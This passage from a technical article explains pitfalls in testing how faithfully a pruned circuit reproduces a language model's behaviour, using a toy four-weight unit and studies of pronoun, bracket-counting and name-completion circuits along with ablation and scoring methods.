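Suppose many nodes in the full model together write 5 units in the direction of the correct token, and $\mathrm{rms}(h) = 10$, so the layer passes on 0.5. A circuit with a few of those nodes might write only 0.5 units. If ablating everything else also reduces $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ to 1, the layer still passes on 0.5, and the circuit appears to supply the whole signal although it writes only a tenth of it.

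Drori found that pruning did shrink the residual stream before the last normalisation layer. The remedy is to run the full model first, save the number each normalisation layer divides by, and use those values when running the circuit. In the example, the circuit would then pass on only 0.05. With the saved values, the search needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

Freezing the scales did not always make the circuits more faithful. Circuits found with frozen scales worked better on a new kind of prompt in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, which surprised Drori. Freezing them still seems right, because otherwise part of the circuit's performance comes from an amplification that does not occur in the full model.

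### New inputs and repeated searches

A circuit may match the network only on the kind of input used to find it. In the four-weight unit, all four inputs have so far depended on the same signal. On a new input of $(0.1,\ 5,\ 4,\ 0)$, the fourth input is zero, so nothing cancels the contribution of $w_3$.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full unit | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 6.3 |
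| Pair $w_1, w_2$ | 0.3 | 2.0 | – | – | 2.3 |

The error of the pair, which was zero on the original data, is now $(6.3-2.3)^2 = 16$.

Drori found a similar failure in a simplified name task. The model reads a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and should continue with "him", because the pronoun refers to the first name. Every prompt used for the search had one male name and one female name. A circuit could therefore get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

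The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must have used mainly the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different starting masks and data orders. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15, but many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had learned to use the second name. A researcher who ran the search only once could easily have found one of these circuits.

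All 100 runs used the same search settings, which Drori had tuned in advance for that model and task. Other settings might produce circuits that implement the wrong rule more or less often, so the share of bad circuits in these runs is not a general estimate. The result is still a reason to repeat the search and test every circuit on prompts where plausible rules predict different outputs.

A harder test is whether the circuit can be used to predict the full model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues ran this test on their bracket-counting circuit, which closes a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates nesting. The signal should therefore become too weak in a long list. The full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, and its failures matched the strength of the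 signal. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment should strengthen the signal, and it did make the model close a flat list with two brackets.

These predictions are good evidence because Gao and colleagues derived them from the circuit's mechanism and then tested them on the full model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, perhaps because they count brackets in a similar way, or perhaps because long lists are hard for small models.

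### Ablating random and worst-case subsets

Testing new inputs works only if the researcher thinks of the right ones. Researchers can also find parts whose effects cancel by varying which of the excluded parts they ablate. In a reply to Drori, a researcher working on parameter decomposition reported similar failures in circuits made of weight components. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can remove important nodes whose effects cancel so that the circuit still gives the right answer.

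The reply recommends keeping the selected nodes and ablating only some of the others, chosen either at random or by an optimiser to raise the loss as much as possible. If the excluded nodes are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter which of them are ablated.

The pair $w_1, w_2$ fails this test because removing only one of $w_3$ and $w_4$ gives an error of 16, as calculated earlier. The new input above gave the same error, but this test needs no new data.

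According to the reply, this kind of test also removes the need to freeze the normalisation layers. One likely reason is that the optimiser can leave many of the excluded nodes in place, which keeps the residual stream near its normal size.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more general argument for the stricter test. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for every training example, each designed only to reproduce the network's output on that example. If the test removes all the other sets, every example has a tiny and perfectly accurate explanation, but together these explanations form a lookup table that doesn't show how the network works. The stricter test requires the same output when any of the other sets remain, which rules out the lookup table because the remaining sets would interfere with the output.

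The same requirement makes it possible to combine explanations. If circuit $S_1$ explains one input and circuit $S_2$ another, their union should give approximately the right output on both. Researchers could then build an account of a whole network from many small circuits. A circuit that works only when everything else is absent can't be combined in this way.

The reply suggests keeping a worst-case search from being too strict by making the optimiser choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so that it cannot exploit noise on each input separately. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a circuit should at least withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform when studying or editing the model.

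### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check whether the right parts are in the circuit. Researchers usually also claim to know what those parts represent, and *causal scrubbing*, a method from 2022, tests that claim as well. Gao and colleagues describe the method as two conditions.

1. If the explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance.
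2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value the node takes on the pretraining data should not affect performance.

Suppose a researcher claims that only the sign of a node's value matters, and that it is positive in double-quoted strings and negative in single-quoted ones. The node's value from one double-quoted string should then work equally well in any other.

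Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. They tested how much the exact size of an activation matters by restricting each node in a circuit to two possible values. This often worked, but not for every task. One node in the bracket circuit, for example, needs three values, one each for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list.

One attention query in the quotation-mark circuit seemed to be constant. Fixing it at a constant value raised the loss on the pretraining data by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The constant is therefore a good approximation, though not an exact one.

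Gao and colleagues fixed irrelevant nodes at their mean instead of varying them across the full range of normal values. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They think mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural activations should harm performance far more often than they help. They relied on the necessity test to reduce the chance that the ablation had removed variation the model needs, but they say full confidence will require some version of causal scrubbing.

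The four-weight unit is a counterexample to the defence of mean ablation. Every input has a mean of zero, so mean ablation removes $w_3$ and $w_4$, and the remaining pair gets a perfect score and also passes the necessity test. Such coincidences may be rare among random circuits, but a search for small circuits with a low loss will favour them. Drori's results fit this concern but do not settle it, because they come from zero ablation. In hindsight, Drori thinks that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have needed about 100 nodes even to match a pronoun to a name.

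Resampling does not always solve the problem either. If the replacement inputs for $w_3$ and $w_4$ both come from the same example, their contributions still cancel and the pair's error stays at zero. If they come from separate examples, the signal has opposite signs half the time, and the average error is 32. So the second condition is strict only if each node gets its own random replacement.

### Parts that matter only together

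A circuit can also omit parts that seem unimportant on their own, and ranking nodes by single ablation will not reliably find them. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated alone, then tried to measure a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the top 20 nodes it contained. All the circuits scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere with no clear meaning. Drori suspects that these nodes only keep the other activations in their normal range. A low score is therefore hard to interpret.

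*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) selected features of a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which one feature can write to several later layers, and studied their joint effects in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Testing features one at a time often showed no effect because other features compensated. On average, only 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had a measurable effect alone, so ranking features by their single effects became arbitrary beyond about 200 features.

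They therefore began with a gradient-based ranking and reconsidered the features near the cutoff. If $M$ is how much of the model's performance a set of features restores, the *synergy* of a borderline feature $b$ and a selected feature $c$ is

$$\mathrm{Syn}(b,c) = M(\{b,c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\}).$$

Testing every pair would have taken too long, so each borderline feature was compared with eight of the selected ones. A positive median synergy raised a feature's score, but a negative one did not lower it.

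One feature that this step recovered responds to tokens beginning with J, such as "Jacob". It had positive synergy (0.156) with a feature for given names, which suggests that the first letter helps the model recognise the name. It had negative synergy (−0.375) with a feature for "Jacob" itself, probably because the two carry much the same information. These explanations are plausible, but the synergy scores show only that the features interact, not how.

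The next table compares three rankings on name completion, with 50 feature activations kept per prompt. Relevance patching replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation.

| | KL, Llama | Margin recovered, Llama | KL, Gemma | Margin recovered, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 1.32 | 15% | 0.86 | 26% |
| Gradient ranking | 1.33 | 27% | 0.91 | 29% |
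| Gradient ranking with synergy | 1.22 | 30% | 0.82 | 34% |

Fifty features chosen with synergy did about as well on KL divergence as 75 chosen by gradients alone. The advantage disappeared in circuits of 400 or more features, which had room for most of the useful ones. Even the best 50 recovered only about a third of the margin between the two names, so they are far from a complete explanation.

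Synergy can be calculated for weights too. In the four-weight unit, let $M$ be the reduction in error compared with keeping no weights. Then $w_3$ and $w_4$ have a synergy of 32, because $w_3$ cancels the large error that $w_4$ adds when kept alone, but keeping both is no better than keeping neither, and worse than keeping only $w_3$. The pair $w_1, w_2$ has a synergy of −1.2, because each can partly replace the other. High synergy shows that two weights depend on each other, but they may still make a poor circuit by themselves.

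### How the score is computed

A circuit's score depends on the measure as well as on the circuit. The share of the margin recovered, as in the table above, is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L(C) - L(\varnothing)}{L(M) - L(\varnothing)},$$

where $L(C)$ is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, $L(M)$ is that of the full model, and $L(\varnothing)$ is that of the fully corrupted model. KL divergence instead compares the predictions for every token. The two measures can rank methods differently. In both models, relevance patching had a slightly better KL divergence than the plain gradient ranking but recovered less of the margin.

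Averages can also hide large differences between prompts. For relevance patching in Gemma, the average recovery was 26%, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. The order of averaging matters most when a few prompts have small margins. For example, if the corrupted model has a margin of zero on both of two prompts, the full model has margins of 4 and 0.2, and the circuit has margins of 3.2 and 0.6, then averaging the margins first gives a recovery of $1.9/2.1$, or 90%. Calculating recovery for each prompt first gives 80% and 300%, which average 190%. Reporting the results for each prompt, or at least their spread, is therefore better.

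The replacement value can change the score too. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a language model picks up a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. The test keeps 67 attention heads and the late MLPs, and replaces the output of all other heads at the position where the model answers. Each prompt has two versions with different pairs of labels. Taking the replacement values from a reference that mixed the versions, or resampling them from the other version of the same prompt, moved the results by up to one nat in either direction. A one-nat change in the difference between two logits changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 2.7.

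The same test leaves every earlier position in the prompt untouched, so it can show that the selected heads are enough to read out the answer, but not that they are enough to produce the information they read. A faithfulness score should always be reported with a description of what the test left intact.

Comparing circuits from different models also requires equal faithfulness. Masks trained with the same penalty can reach different accuracies in different models, and a circuit can be smaller simply because it reproduces less of the behaviour. Zhang therefore compared class circuits only at matched fidelity. Larger circuits also share more nodes by chance, so Zhang measured overlap as the number of nodes common to nearly all the class circuits divided by the average circuit size.
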